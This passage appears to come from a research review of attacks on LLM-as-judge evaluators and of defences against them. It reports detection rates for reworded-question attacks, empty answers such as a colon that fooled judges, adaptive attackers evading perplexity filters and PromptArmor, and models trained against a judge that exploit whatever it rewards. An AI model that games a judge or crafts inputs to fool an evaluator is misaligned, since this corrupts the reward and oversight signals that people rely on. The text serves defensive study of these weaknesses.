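| Judge | Reworded questions approved (%) | Correct answers approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8 → 0.2 | 98.5 → 98.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 → 0.2 | 97.7 → 95.2 |
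| GPT-4o | 95.8 → 0.3 | 97.8 → 94.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.2 → 2.5 | 97.5 → 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8 → 21.2 | 90.2 → 87.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7 → 44.2 | 89.0 → 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 → 5.5 | 89.3 → 20.2 |

For the stronger models, the second check stopped nearly every attack and lowered the share of correct answers accepted by at most about 3 percentage points. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 19 of the 600 correct answers as attacks, and o1 flagged none. The check was useless for Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 375 of the 600 correct answers. This model had also approved most of the wrong answers in the first check, so it could barely do the task.

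The wording of the prompts undermines these results. Under the first check's prompt, the judge should output 1, a pass, if the input "aligns with the question". A reworded question does, so judges that approved it were arguably following their instructions. The second check's prompt repeats the rule and adds that it applies even to a paraphrase. The near-perfect detection therefore shows that strong models can recognise a reworded question when a prompt describes one. It is much weaker evidence that the method would catch other blind attacks. Liu and colleagues didn't pursue direct commands because, they report, modern models had resisted them in early tests.

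The method could also miss the empty answers that fooled judges in the training runs. If a judge approves a colon because the judge's own solution matches the true reference, the colon passes the first check. It fails the second because the judge's solution doesn't match "penguin", and a correct answer would produce the same two results.

For groundedness, the equivalent is to swap the passages. If a judge rates the claim about Gustave Eiffel's company as supported by the two tower passages, and equally supported by a recipe for onion soup, it is relying on what it learned in training. This would directly test the weakness that Ramprasad and Wallace found in GPT-4o mini. The test would not work under DeepEval's definition, however, because a soup recipe contradicts nothing in the answer. Every honest answer would pass with both the original passages and the recipe, and so would look like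 an attack.

### Attackers who adapt

These studies did not test most of the defences above against an adaptive attacker, who knows about a defence and designs edits to get past it. Li, Xu and colleagues list such attackers as future work, and Liu and colleagues used only one kind of attack, which was not designed to evade the second check. Raina and colleagues cite earlier arguments that an adaptive attacker can evade perplexity filters, which is plausible because fluent text has low perplexity. Among the input filters, however, PromptArmor was tested against new edits chosen to evade it, and distracting text was the hardest for it to remove.

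Keeping a prompt or a list of nuggets secret does not remove the need for such tests, because Clarke's team exploited UMBRELA's weaknesses with a different prompt.

The retrained judges have had the most thorough testing. Li, Wu and Liu ran their search again on these judges, and none of the 50 strings it proposed for Omni-Judge or the 807 for Qwen3-30B changed a verdict. The Qwen3-30B result is more convincing, because the same search had been very successful on the original version. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence, since the search had found almost no strings that worked on more than one question even before retraining.

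They also searched two other models with a new random starting point and found 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. Against these, the ensemble FPR was 10.3% for the hardened Qwen3-30B, up from 0.4% in the earlier test. For Omni-Judge it was 31.0% after plain training and 12.3% after balanced training. Part of the rise for Qwen3-30B may come from the larger number of strings, but the hardened judge still accepts some of them.

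A model trained against a judge acts somewhat like an adaptive attacker, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards. The hardened Qwen3-30B judge withstood 20 such training runs, though each used a model of only 0.5 billion parameters and lasted only 500 steps. Li, Wu and Liu also trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but only against the original judge, so they did not test whether a more capable model would get past the hardened judge.
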